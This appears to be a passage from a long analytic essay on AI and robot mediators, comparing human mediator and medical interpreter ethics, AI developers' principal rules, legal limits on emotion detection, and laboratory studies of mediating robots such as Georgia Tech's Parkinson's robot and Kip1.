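Withdrawing also has a different effect when the mediator is a machine. When a human mediator withdraws, the meeting usually stops. If an AI mediator withdrew in the clinic, the appointment would continue, and the patient would still be sitting next to the son who talks over her. Withdrawing keeps a mediator from taking part in a bad process, but it doesn't protect anyone unless someone else takes over.

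### Warning about an unfair bargain

Mediators have argued for decades over whether they may warn a party that a bargain is unfair. In 1981 Lawrence Susskind argued that environmental mediators should accept some responsibility for the fairness of the agreements they help to produce. Joseph Stulberg replied that mediators are useful because they are neutral, and that they give up their neutrality by becoming answerable for the outcome. People who favour a warning can cite the word "informed" in the *Model Standards*, while their opponents can cite the duty to avoid even the appearance of partiality.

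Family mediators have gone further than most: the 2000 version of their separate standards listed, as one reason to consider suspending or ending a mediation, that the parties are about to make an agreement the mediator reasonably believes to be unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided. A $5,000 mistake on a workshop falls far short of that, so even under the 2000 standards a mediator would let the seller make it. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* lists self-determination and domestic abuse among the subjects its drafters revisited.

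In October 2025 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 518, which covers what a mediator may say once it does speak. It is the association's first opinion to apply lawyers' conduct rules directly to lawyers who mediate. According to JAMS's *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation*, the opinion holds them to a higher standard of truthfulness than lawyers who negotiate for a client. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains that mediators, unlike negotiating lawyers, may not puff (talk up a position), because parties reasonably rely on a neutral for a candid assessment. So if the seller asks whether $95,000 is a good price, the mediator can decline to answer, but it can't say yes just to close the deal.

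The opinion also separates legal information from legal advice. The mediator could tell the seller she is free to walk away until she signs, which is information, but telling her she ought to would be advice. McCarrell (2026), writing for bankruptcy lawyers, adds that parties new to mediation may mistakenly believe the mediator is there to protect their interests.

That mistaken belief makes an occasional warning risky. Suppose that in the morning the mediator reminds the seller about her other offer. In the afternoon she agrees to a clause that makes her liable for the roof, and the mediator, which never checks such clauses, stays quiet. She may reasonably take its silence as approval. A mediator that gives any warnings should therefore tell both parties beforehand what it looks for and what it ignores. This removes one way in which a well-meant warning can leave someone worse informed,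 though it doesn't settle the argument between Susskind and Stulberg.

### How medical interpreters step in by degrees

A medical interpreter also sits between two people, one of whom is often ill and unfamiliar with the system. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, an American body, published a code of ethics in 2004 and the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* in 2005. *Interpreter Advocacy in Healthcare Encounters* (Kontrimas, Langan and colleagues, 2021), written for the Council, explains how the two fit together. The *California Standards for Healthcare Interpreters* (California Healthcare Interpreters Association, 2002) describe four roles, each more complex and more controversial than the one before.

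The interpreter's basic job is to relay everything each person says, including the tone, without adding anything. This job includes managing the flow of talk. Under the Council's standards, an interpreter may step in when two people speak at once, or when a speaker gives the listener no chance to ask a question or comment. An AI mediator could do the same for the patient whose son keeps answering.

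The next step is to clarify. An interpreter who doesn't understand a phrase asks the speaker to repeat it. If the patient and doctor have been talking about different things for several exchanges and neither has noticed, the interpreter may stop them and point it out. Under the Californian guidance, an interpreter should preferably wait until someone asks for help with a confusing word, unless communication is seriously impaired.

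When a misunderstanding comes from cultural differences, the interpreter may suggest what is going wrong. Kontrimas and colleagues want the interpreter to offer this as a hypothesis, because knowing a patient's culture doesn't make the interpreter an expert on that patient. The interpreter then goes back to relaying speech while the patient and doctor work out whether the suggestion is right.

An interpreter may also supply a missing fact. In an example from Kontrimas and colleagues, a patient tells a nurse that he stopped taking an antibiotic early, and the nurse promises to tell the doctor. The doctor talks to the patient and is about to leave without mentioning it. The interpreter tells the doctor that the patient had a question about the antibiotic, and tells the patient what she has said. He can then decide whether to ask it. Kontrimas and colleagues don't count this as advocacy, because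 the interpreter hasn't taken the patient's side or pressed anyone to act.

Advocacy, the last step, means speaking on someone's behalf and trying to persuade others to act. The Council's code permits it only when a patient's "health, well-being, or dignity is at risk" and less intrusive actions have failed. Suppose a nurse puts a blood pressure cuff on an arm where the interpreter knows the patient has a port (a device under the skin for giving drugs). The interpreter first says that she believes there is a port in that arm. Most nurses would stop, but if this one starts pumping anyway, the interpreter tells the nurse to stop and explains why.

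Kontrimas and colleagues turn the rule into six questions:

1. Can someone verify the information behind the concern?
2. Has the interpreter made sure that her own feelings aren't driving it?
3. Is she reasonably certain that nobody else will catch the problem in time?
4. Has the patient confirmed the information and understood the risk?
5. Has she tried every milder intervention?
6. Is the danger still there?

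An interpreter who answers "no" to any of the six questions should not advocate. This rule guards well against unwarranted advocacy, but it also misses some cases that warrant it. Suppose she recognises each condition 90% of the time when it holds, and the six judgments are independent. She would then advocate in 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the cases that warranted it. The missed cases matter less than they seem to, because she tries milder steps first and these usually solve the problem. An AI mediator that copied the checklist without the milder steps would leave more of these problems unsolved.

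It is harder for an interpreter to judge whether a patient's dignity is at risk than whether she has a port in her arm. A doctor's brusqueness alone doesn't justify stepping in, since many patients cope with it well. Kontrimas and colleagues tell interpreters to watch the patient for disorientation, incoherence or withdrawal, and to consider advocacy only if the patient is struggling to take part and the doctor isn't responding. On that advice, a mediator in the clinic would pay less attention to how often the son speaks and more to whether his mother is withdrawing. It would also need to know how she normally behaves, or it might mistake her slow speech for distress.

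### Objections to advocacy

Some interpreters think advocacy should not be part of their profession. A significant majority of those the Council surveyed wanted it in the code, but the dispute continued. One objection is that an interpreter who argues for a course of action is no longer just helping two people communicate. Kontrimas and colleagues answer that advocacy is a rarely used part of the same job, although they agree that it changes the interpreter's stance. They also describe interpreters who think they must prevent everything that could go wrong and end up speaking for patients who could have spoken for themselves.

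Intervening can also lead to retaliation. The California Healthcare Interpreters Association warns that a doctor who resents the intervention may give the patient worse care, and that the interpreter may find it harder to work with that doctor again. The association therefore leaves advocacy to the discretion of trained and experienced interpreters. An AI mediator has no career at risk, but its intervention could still harm the patient, who has to rely on the same doctor.

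Kontrimas and colleagues leave one conflict unresolved. If a patient at risk of serious harm asks the interpreter not to speak, the interpreter may explain that she has a professional duty to prevent harm. If the patient still doesn't want her to speak, respect for his autonomy conflicts with the duty to protect him, and each interpreter has to decide which comes first. The developer of an AI mediator can't decide case by case in the same way, because the mediator's instructions or training will favour one answer across thousands of conversations.

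Interpreters and mediators also have different rules about private messages. An interpreter who speaks for herself must say so, and if she talks to one person, she must promptly tell the other what was said. The Californian guidance suggests a private word only in extreme circumstances, such as a threat to a patient's safety. Mediators routinely meet each party alone and keep what they hear to themselves. A discreet note on the son's phone would therefore be acceptable from a mediator but would break an interpreter's rules. In the clinic, the interpreter's rule seems the better default, since the patient may already feel that people are discussing her behind her back.

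Remote interpreters find all of this harder. They have often never met the patient, they miss body language, and someone can disconnect them with one tap. Kontrimas and colleagues add that many people treat a remote interpreter as a piece of technology. An AI mediator has the same handicaps, which is a reason to keep it on the lower steps.

### Whom an AI assistant works for

The professional codes assume that a mediator or interpreter serves both people, whereas AI developers start by asking whose instructions the assistant should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude acts for its "principals", who are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it, and it generally trusts them in that order. Claude should care about the interests and wellbeing of the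 other people in a conversation, called "non-principals", but it doesn't take instructions from them.

In their translation example, the person who asked for the translation is a principal, and the other person in the conversation is not. A human medical interpreter would owe the patient and the doctor the same service. If Claude is translating for the patient, the doctor can count on its honesty but can't tell it how to work.

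In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. If it works for the second buyer, it has no duty to remind the seller of her $100,000 offer, but it must not tell her that it has lapsed. If it works for the seller, Askell and colleagues want it to consider the goal behind her request and to voice concerns while respecting her right to make decisions about her own life.

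In October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values. Three of them, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), bear directly on mediation. Faithfulness to human intent means helping people pursue what matters to them. Human agency means strengthening their ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant professional norms. It therefore extends to people who never gave the model an instruction, and it gives a model acting as a mediator a reason to follow mediators' rules about impartiality and private sessions.

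Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new spec similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. He complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A dispute between two people with an equal claim on the assistant is one such case.

### When both parties are users

Suppose the son installs an assistant on his own phone and brings it to the appointment. Under Anthropic's definitions, he is the user and his mother is a non-principal, so the assistant should be considerate towards her but acts on his behalf. If the clinic provides the assistant and both of them talk to it, both are users and the clinic is the operator. The mother's standing would therefore depend on who set up the account, even if the conversation were word for word the same.

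Anthropic's order of trust helps when an operator and a user disagree, but it doesn't by itself put one user above another. If the son tells the assistant to stop interrupting and his mother tells it to carry on, their conflicting instructions have equal authority. The clinic, as the operator, could settle this in its instructions, for example by letting each of them refuse help only for themselves. If it doesn't, the model has to make up its own rule.

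OpenAI's values don't settle the matter either, but they support some interventions more than others. Faithfulness to intent gives conflicting guidance in the workshop sale, because the seller wants a high price and the buyer wants a low one. Respect for human agency is easier to apply to both sides. Asking each side privately what they will do without a deal helps both to choose, whereas recommending a price would take away some of that choice. In the clinic, the same value supports offering the patient the next turn, but not answering for her.

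When both parties are users, the assistant's role under the developers' rules is close to that of a facilitative human mediator, but only if the operator has said that the assistant serves both.

### Legal limits on listening

A mediator has to hear a conversation to judge when to step in, and the law restricts listening. In the United States, federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant agrees. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, which in a clinic includes the doctor. Its law covers electronic eavesdropping as well as recording, so deleting the audio afterwards doesn't remove the need to ask for consent.

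A guide on the website of Virginia's courts, *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, advises mediators to disclose any technology they use, get informed consent from all parties, and let people opt out of the mediation if they are uncomfortable with the technology. UMass Amherst (2026) reports that two dispute-resolution bodies have released guidance on AI for mediators, judges and other neutrals. Both documents address human professionals who use AI as a tool. If the AI is the only mediator, the clinic or the company that supplies it has to explain the technology to the parties.

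Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but not from written text. An AI mediator on a video call between an employee and her manager is therefore not allowed to infer from her voice that she is angry, but the ban doesn't stop it from inferring this from a typed chat.

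A clinic is the doctor's workplace, so a mediator that monitored the doctor's voice for irritation could fall under the ban. The medical exception depends on the system's purpose, so a tool that tracks a doctor's temper doesn't qualify just because it is used in a clinic. A system intended for a patient's therapy has a much better claim to the exception.

The Act's recitals exclude pain and fatigue from the meaning of "emotion" because they are physical states. They also exclude detecting an obvious gesture or expression, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A mediator may therefore notice that the patient started to speak and her son cut her off, and offer her the next turn without guessing how she feels about it.

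## The Parkinson's robot: written rules, expert review and a test of the detector

Guessing how someone feels is especially hard when she has Parkinson's disease. The disease weakens control of the facial muscles, and patients often develop facial masking, which leaves the face blank whatever they feel. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Tufts University worked on a robot that would sit with a patient and her caregiver and step in when their conversation went wrong. They published all its rules, including the lines it speaks, so readers can work out when it would intervene and whom it would correct.

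### Why a blank face misleads caregivers

People judge interest, warmth and mood partly from the face. In *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Pettinati and Arkin summarise research by Linda Tickle-Degnen of Tufts, who found that professionals judged Parkinson's patients with stronger masking to be less sociable, less mentally able and more depressed. Masking can also affect posture and tone of voice, so a caregiver can't easily check one signal against another.

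This mistake may lead to patients receiving less care. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) describes an experiment in which people without medical training watched interviews with chronically or terminally ill patients and offered the least help to those who showed little emotion. In another experiment, doctors who read about a hypothetical patient were three times as likely to recommend intensive care if the patient was described as upbeat and courageous instead of sad and discouraged. Neither experiment studied masking, but a patient with a blank face could easily receive less care in the same way.

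Her words are a better guide than her face. When people with Parkinson's talk about activities that frustrate them, they use more negative language, but their nonverbal behaviour doesn't change significantly. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz suggest that a robot could tell the people around a patient to pay attention to her words instead of her face. This would correct the person who is making the mistake, and it would need no detector, because the robot could give this advice once, at the start of a first appointment.

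### A governor adapted from a military robot

*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes the robot's first rules. Shim and Arkin adapted a system that Arkin and his colleagues had designed to restrain armed robots. The military version checks each lethal action the robot is about to take against constraints drawn from international humanitarian law, and its only output is permission to fire. The clinic version has to assess what two people are doing and respond to it, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each linked to a set of things the robot can say and do.

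Microphones pick up both voices, and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat detects whether anyone is sitting there. Software turns the signals into true-or-false statements, such as "the patient's voice is over the threshold", and compares them with the six rules.

| Rule | When it applies | What the robot says |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual loudness | "Let's calm down now", or a question about whether the patient is upset |
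| Foul language | The patient uses more than a set number of foul words | The same |
| Interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, and it is more than an "uh-huh" | The same |
| Withdrawal | The patient stays quiet for longer than a set time | A remark on the silence, a request to answer, or a joke |
| Leaving the seat | The seat is empty for longer than a set time | "Could you come back and continue the session?" |
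| Safety | The patient or the caregiver may be at risk | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

To apply the safety rule, the system checks what is happening against a list of dangers that someone has prepared from the patient's medical history and the doctor's instructions.

If several rules apply at once, the robot ranks them in an order set by an expert and breaks ties at random. It speaks only the line from the top-ranked response, but it can add gestures from the others if they don't need the same motors. So if a patient swears while doing something dangerous, the robot gives the safety warning and might add the lowered hand that goes with "calm down". It also keeps a short record of the responses it has tried, and drops one if the same problem continues.

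The yelling rule uses two thresholds, one for loudness and one for duration. The robot spends the first few minutes measuring the average loudness of the patient's voice, *a*, and then counts her as yelling if her voice stays above *a + d* decibels for longer than *t* seconds. Shim and Arkin leave the values of *d* and *t* to be set by experiment. Suppose *a* is 60, *d* is 12 and *t* is 3, so the loudness threshold is 72 decibels. The robot would not count a two-second cry at 80 decibels, which is too short, or ten seconds of speech at 70 decibels, which is too quiet. If her voice stays at 74 decibels for four seconds, the robot turns its head towards her and tells her to calm down. Raising *d* or *t* would produce fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

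Because the robot measures each patient separately, it doesn't scold someone for having a loud voice. But Shim and Arkin observe that patients tend to hold back when therapy begins, which is when the robot takes its measurement. If this patient averages only 54 decibels while she is still shy, the threshold falls to 66, and her ten seconds at 70 decibels now count as yelling, though she may just have relaxed. Loudness doesn't show why someone is loud, and the rule doesn't include an estimate of how likely an intervention is to help.

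An occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules before Shim and Arkin published them. The expert wanted safety to come first and the robot to make more use of the patient's diagnosis and personal history. The expert also warned that the interventions must not blame patients. Shim and Arkin had based the anger rules partly on a manual for treating substance abuse. Under that manual, staff identify the patient's inappropriate behaviour, say that it is not allowed, and spell out the consequences. After the review, Shim and Arkin softened the robot's responses to try to remove the blame, and "Let's calm down now" is the softened wording.

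### Rules for the patient, and almost none for the caregiver

Shim and Arkin want to protect the dignity of both people, but only the patient's behaviour can trigger five of their six rules. A problem on the caregiver's side can also trigger the sixth, the safety rule. If a caregiver shouts, swears, talks over the patient or walks out, the robot will do nothing unless someone is in danger. It also would not react if a caregiver gently told a cheerful, capable woman that she seemed depressed and needed more help, which is the kind of mistake that masking causes.

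Technical limits explain only part of this. Shim and Arkin chose signs that a machine could detect systematically, and a condescending remark is much harder to detect than an empty chair. But a microphone can measure a caregiver's voice as easily as a patient's. A likelier explanation is that the rules came from manuals for teaching staff how to handle patients, in which the difficult person is always the patient.

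In the clinic, where a son keeps answering for his mother, this robot would make matters worse. It has no rule against answering for someone else. If he starts to speak while she pauses to find a word, and she then carries on with her sentence, her speech overlaps his and the robot may tell *her* to calm down. Shim and Arkin describe the interrupting rule as a response to excessive interruption, but its formal condition contains no count, so one overlap is enough. If she gives up and says nothing, the withdrawal rule applies. The robot then at least offers her a turn, as a medical interpreter might, but it remarks that she isn't speaking much today and asks whether she feels bad, as if her mood were the reason for her silence.

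The rule about leaving the seat conflicts with the codes that human mediators follow, which let a party walk out at any time. Shim and Arkin treat staying until the end as the patient's obligation and see an attempt to leave as avoiding something difficult. Sometimes they will be right, and a request to come back is a mild intervention because the patient can ignore it. The robot's record of failed responses is a bigger problem. It keeps the robot from repeating a line that didn't work, but the set has a second line, so a patient who has refused once may then hear "Please follow me!" A designer who accepted self-determination would have the robot accept the patient's first refusal.

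### Nine older people watch the robot

Shim, Arkin and Pettinati put the governor on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in a study published in 2017. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics* that the robot could sense how loudly the patient spoke, whether the patient stood up to leave, and whether the healthcare adviser had asked the patient to take some medicine. Shim and colleagues tested four of the rules: yelling, withdrawal, leaving and safety.

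The researchers recorded actors in scenes where the robot intervened and showed the videos to people aged 60 or over, whom Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, calls the target population. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz report that nine people took part in guided interviews. Participants thought the safety rule was essential and the most appropriate of the four. They disliked the other interventions, which they found judgmental, commanding and critical of the patient. Torres (2017), in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*, quotes one participant's reaction to the idea of a robot telling them to calm down: "I'd smack him." Participants also raised concerns about privacy and asked whether both parties would have agreed to a robot mediator.

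The safety intervention differs from the others in more than its subject. In that scene, the robot tells the adviser that the patient's records show a past reaction to the medicine and that taking it may not be safe. The adviser can check this, and it isn't a criticism of anyone's behaviour. It resembles a medical interpreter telling a nurse about a port in the patient's arm. "Let's calm down" contains no new information, and the patient can only take it as a judgment. (Even the safety line has a flaw, because the robot refers to the patient as "he" while he is sitting there.)

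Participants suggested that the robot should give the caregiver a subtle signal and let the caregiver resolve the problem. This would work well enough when a patient is shouting at a pill bottle, but badly when the caregiver has misread the patient, because the robot would be leaving the problem to the person who caused it. The patient also wouldn't know that the robot had intervened, and medical interpreters' rules are meant to prevent such hidden interventions. None of the rules in the videos concerned the caregiver's behaviour, so the participants never saw the robot correct a caregiver.

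The study can't show how common these objections are, because only nine people took part and they were reacting to acted scenes. They were also chosen by age, not because they had Parkinson's. But they objected to the same thing as the expert, even after Shim and Arkin had reworded the lines, which suggests that the problem is correcting the patient at all. People don't seem to object to robots as such. The group at Tufts had people with Parkinson's discuss their health with a robot interviewer and a human one. The patients preferred the human but reacted positively to the robot, which preserved their dignity as well as the human did.

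### Comparing shame with empathy

Shim's page describes the governor as a component for more extreme situations, such as an outburst. A separate component, the ethical adaptor, deals with quieter harm, when a patient feels ashamed and the caregiver doesn't respond.

Pettinati and Arkin explain how this could work. They start from an existing model of guilt, in which the strength of the emotion depends on the features of a situation and on how easily the person feels it. Applied to shame, it looks like this:

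shame = *s* × (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *c* − *h*)

Each *x* is the strength of one source of shame in an exchange, such as ridicule or a feeling of being out of place, and each *w* is the weight of that source. The letter *h* stands for the person's own threshold for shame, *s* is another weight, and *c* is a constant. The robot calculates a similar score for the empathy that the caregiver shows, and acts when the two scores are too far apart. Suppose the permitted gap is 2 points. If the patient's shame is 7 and the caregiver's empathy is 6, the robot does nothing. If the empathy is 3, the gap is 4, and the robot makes a small movement to alert the caregiver. (These numbers are invented, and Pettinati and Arkin leave the real limits to later studies. They also want to avoid too much empathy.)

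This design attributes the mistake to the caregiver, as Tickle-Degnen's research did, but it relies heavily on the sensors. Pettinati and Arkin propose to measure shame mainly by counting words such as "alienated" or "worthless", which suits patients whose faces reveal little. They would add signals such as heart rate and skin response, but the research they cite for recognising emotions from those signals studied healthy people, so it may not apply to someone with Parkinson's.

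### A model based on transformative mediation

The approach changed again with *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018), which bases its model on transformative mediation. This style of mediation, from Bush and Folger, puts each party's voice and recognition of the other ahead of a settlement. Pettinati and Arkin call the caregiver the higher-power member of the pair and the patient the lower-power one, because the patient relies on the caregiver for physical wellbeing.

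The robot looks for six problems, three in the caregiver's behavior and three in the patient's. The caregiver may be inattentive or aggressive (termed "insensitivity" in the model), express goodwill in a confusing way (such as a kind remark in an irritated voice), or fail to respond when the patient is upset. The patient may be withdrawn or hostile ("negativity"), give conflicting signs of distress, or fail to take in the caregiver's warmth.

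Each problem has a matching kind of behaviour. For instance, the robot encourages empathy in an insensitive caregiver and tries to lift a withdrawn patient's spirits. If it detects several problems, it deals with the most important one and chooses a suitable action at random, using weights that it updates as it goes. It can also do nothing, and Pettinati and Arkin want a healthy relationship to develop without the robot's help.

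Bush and Folger might still have doubts about a machine that encourages one party to be more empathetic, since they object to mediators who try to change people. The robot's usefulness also depends on whether it can recognise the six problems, so the researchers decided to test this before letting it intervene.

### An argument about guns on campus

For the first stage, published in 2019, the researchers staged disagreements about a change in Georgia law that let permit holders carry concealed guns on campus. They brought 31 Georgia Tech students with strong opinions about the law into the laboratory. Each student met a confederate, a member of the research team posing as another participant, who always took the opposite side. The two had 15 minutes to produce a single argument for one position, and the student believed that its strength would determine what both were paid. One of them, the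 higher-power member, would present the final argument and could ignore everything the other had said.

The confederate began by dismissing the student's first point. After that he mirrored the student, so if the student acknowledged his view, he gave some acknowledgment in return. A humanoid robot stood nearby, blinking and occasionally swinging an arm, but did not respond to the conversation. The researchers excluded one session because the robot failed to move and two because the student recognised the confederate as one of the team. That left 28 students, 14 in each role.

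On average, students disagreed that the robot was disruptive, and several said they forgot about it. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, 44 people answered personal questions in front of an attentive robot, a motionless one or a stuffed toy. The three groups revealed about the same amount. A silent robot mediator therefore seems to do little harm, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of 13 to 16 people.

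Two people then watched the recordings of the arguments and judged each stretch of conversation. One of them was an experimenter, and the other didn't know the purpose of the study. They agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is the amount of agreement beyond chance divided by the most that would have been possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

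Kappa was 0.526 for negativity and 0.551 for insensitivity. If each rater finds the problem in half of the segments, they will agree half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of segments.

The raters saw signs of weakness, such as uncertainty or frustration, in 40% of an average lower-power student's segments and 49% of a higher-power student's. But the students said they had been able to express themselves and the other person had understood their views, with average scores between 4 and 5 out of 5. They also reported very little emotional conflict. Perhaps they were being polite about the experiment, or the raters noticed something the students had missed. If the students were right, a robot that learned from the raters would often offer support to people who didn't think they needed any.

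### What the detector caught

The researchers built a detector for two of the six problems, negativity in the lower-power person and insensitivity in the higher-power one. It used a webcam and a microphone on the student's lapel to measure how loud, fast and broken up the student's speech was, and whether the student was facing the confederate. It reported a problem only when several of these signs indicated one. The researchers then compared its reports with the labels on which both raters agreed, so the test left out the segments that people found hard to judge.

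| Problem | Precision | Recall | Caught, per 1,000 real cases | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity (lower-power person) | 0.42 | 0.385 | 385 | 615 | about 530 |
| Insensitivity (higher-power person) | 0.516 | 0.211 | 211 | 789 | about 200 |

In the earlier example with invented scores, the thresholds were 0.20 for a warning and about 0.45 for an interruption. An alarm for negativity has a 0.42 probability of being correct, so it would justify a warning but not an interruption. An alarm for insensitivity, at 0.516, would narrowly justify an interruption. This assumes that an intervention is warranted whenever the problem is real. If a fifth of insensitive moments would pass harmlessly, the probability that an intervention is warranted falls to 0.516 × 0.8, or about 0.41, and a warning is the better choice.

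The detector's usefulness also depends on how common negativity was. If it was present in 40% of the segments, like weakness in general, the detector was close to useless. Negativity would be present in 42% of the segments where the detector raised an alarm and 39% of those where it didn't, so the robot would have almost the same reason to warn in both. If negativity was present in only 20% of the segments, the figures would be 42% and 15%. The alarm would then separate segments above the warning threshold from those below it, and the detector would be worth having even though it missed most of the segments where negativity was present.

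Some of the errors had simple causes. Excited students spoke loudly and fast, and the detector classified this as hostility. The microphone sometimes picked up the confederate's voice, which was then treated as a quiet remark by the student. Other students said dismissive things to the confederate in a monotone, which the detector couldn't detect because it didn't analyse words. Ignoring words is a serious weakness in a robot for people with Parkinson's, because masking flattens the voice and leaves the words as the best evidence of what a patient feels.

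The detector did better at judging a whole conversation. It flagged no segments in the one discussion where the raters agreed there was no negativity. In three of the five discussions where they agreed that most segments were negative, it flagged more than 40% of the segments.

This fits the researchers' advice that a robot's early interventions be positive and assume nothing about anyone's feelings. The robot might encourage the two people to face each other and say what they think, which does little harm if the alarm was false. It should draw attention to an emotion only after several detections. If negativity is present 20% of the time and lasts from one segment to the next, one alarm puts its probability at 0.42, and a second would raise it to about 0.68, well above the threshold for interrupting. But this holds only if the detector's errors are independent, and many are not. A student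 with a loud voice, or a webcam at a bad angle, will cause the same false alarm repeatedly. A robot that waits for repeated signs should therefore look for different kinds of sign, such as a hostile phrase after a raised voice.

The second stage was to repeat the procedure with an autonomous robot that intervened. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Michael Pettinati* (2020), which announces the defence of his thesis on the whole project, describes a series of studies comparing an intervening robot with an unengaged one. It concludes cautiously that the results "show the potential for robots to make positive differences" in how people communicate. The argument about guns is also a limited model of a caring relationship. A patient who depends on her caregiver every day has far more to lose by disagreeing with him than a student does, and in the first stage, students in the lower-power role appeared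 no weaker than those in the higher-power role.

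## Laboratory experiments with robots in live disagreements

The robot in Pettinati and Arkin's first experiment watched an argument without intervening. Other researchers have had a robot intervene while people disagreed, to measure the effect.

*Social Mediation through Robots* (Weisswange, Javed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 116 papers on robots that try to improve how people in a group work together or treat each other. The papers describe 89 designs, half of them for two people. Only about a tenth of the designs respond to a conflict. Another 36 act at preset times or when the group reaches a certain point in its task, and none reacts explicitly to anyone's emotions.

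### Speaking up when a conflict starts

*Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict* (Jung, Martelaro and Hinds, 2015) tested what happens when a robot responds to an insult. Fifty-seven teams, each made up of two students who didn't know each other and a confederate, solved a problem under time pressure. The confederate made either an attack about the task or a personal one. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which spoke up to repair the damage in some teams and let the attack pass in others. Participants rated their mood, the conflict in the team and the confederate's contribution, and the researchers measured each team's performance.

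Teams became more aware of the conflict when the robot responded to a personal attack, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Without the robot's help, they tended to suppress the conflict. The paper's abstract does not report that the robot improved people's impressions of the attacker, although some later summaries say it did.

Jung and colleagues interpret this result favourably because the robot drew attention to a broken norm, which could help a team deal with the problem, though a designer who wants calm meetings might call it a failure. Their abstract reports an effect only on awareness, and people can notice an insult more without getting over it. In the clinic, a similar remark might make everyone notice that the son keeps talking over his mother. That would help if she wanted them to notice, but not if she had decided to let it go.

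*Stop. I See a Conflict Happening* (Shen, Slovak and Jung, 2018) tested whether conflicts between young children ended better when a robot mediated. The researchers invited 32 pairs of children aged 3 to 6 to a 50-minute play session with a robot called Keepon, which a hidden operator controlled. In both the mediation and control groups, Keepon told the children when to move on to the next of five activities. In the mediation group, it also signalled, whenever possible, that a dispute over a toy was starting and suggested constructive ways to settle it. In the control group, it stayed out of disputes. The researchers coded how each conflict ended.

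Children in the mediation group were more likely to resolve their conflicts constructively. The researchers concluded that a key part of the robot's job was to flag the start of a conflict. They also checked whether children paused after the robot intervened. Weisswange and colleagues report that pauses were associated with successful resolutions.

This explanation makes sense, because a child who stops pulling on a toy can listen to a suggestion, but the link between pausing and resolution doesn't prove it. Children in a mild dispute may be more willing to pause and to share, which would produce the same pattern even if the flag did nothing. The robot also flagged the dispute and offered advice together, so comparing the two groups can't show which helped.

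The result may not carry over to adults either. Keepon was already running the session, and young children are used to someone stepping in when they fight over a toy. The older people who watched Georgia Tech's robot tell a patient to calm down found it judgmental.

### Reacting without words

Kip1 is a lamp-like robot about 30 centimetres tall, with no face, screen or voice. Hoffman, Zuckerman and colleagues introduced it in 2015 in *Design and Evaluation of a Peripheral Robotic Conversation Companion*. They hoped that someone who raised their voice would feel slightly bad for the robot and then think about how they sounded to their partner.

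A smartphone measures the conversation's loudness in two-second windows. After ten consecutive windows of talk (20 seconds), Kip1 stretches towards one of the speakers in a gesture meant to look curious. If it picks up a loud noise, it shrinks and shivers for five seconds, as if scared. A single loud moment triggers this reaction, so a burst of laughter could set it off. Georgia Tech's yelling rule, by contrast, waits until a voice has stayed loud for some time. Kip1 also can't detect which speaker was loud.

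The researchers tested Kip1 on 30 couples aged 21 to 30. Each couple spent 15 minutes discussing a real disagreement that both partners had rated as severe, on a subject such as money, in-laws or sex. Kip1 reacted to the conversation for half of the couples and made the same slow breathing movement throughout for the others. Software controlled the robot in both groups.

| Measure | Reacting robot | Breathing robot | Significant difference? |
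|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the robot, per couple | 42.6 | 24.4 | Yes |
| Spoken references to the robot, per couple | 5.63 | 3.03 | No |
| Comfort with the robot (1 to 7) | 4.06 | 3.63 | No |
| Robot's friendliness, warmth and similar traits (1 to 7) | 3.62 | 2.61 | Yes |
| Robot's similarity to oneself (1 to 7) | 1.73 | 1.23 | Yes |

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the robot was intriguing without being distracting. Their evidence that it wasn't distracting is weak. Couples mentioned the reacting robot almost twice as often as the breathing one, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference. From the reported figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to more than five extra mentions per conversation. The evidence for empathy is also weak, since a similarity score of 1.73 out of 7 is still close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers did not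 measure whether couples argued less aggressively, and left that to later work.

In the recordings, two couples reacted very differently to Kip1's shivering. In one couple, the woman was making a point loudly when the man looked at the robot. She followed his gaze and joked that it was having an epileptic fit. They both laughed, and instead of arguing back, he said that they simply had different opinions. In the other couple, the man spoke so aggressively that Kip1 kept shivering. It had correctly detected his loud voice, but he called it stupid and ignored it from then on. His partner glanced at it nervously whenever he was particularly loud.

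Kip1's silent gestures could also disrupt a calm conversation. Early in the first couple's discussion, the woman was speaking quietly when the robot leaned towards her with its curious gesture. She stopped mid-sentence, laughed and said that it stressed her out.

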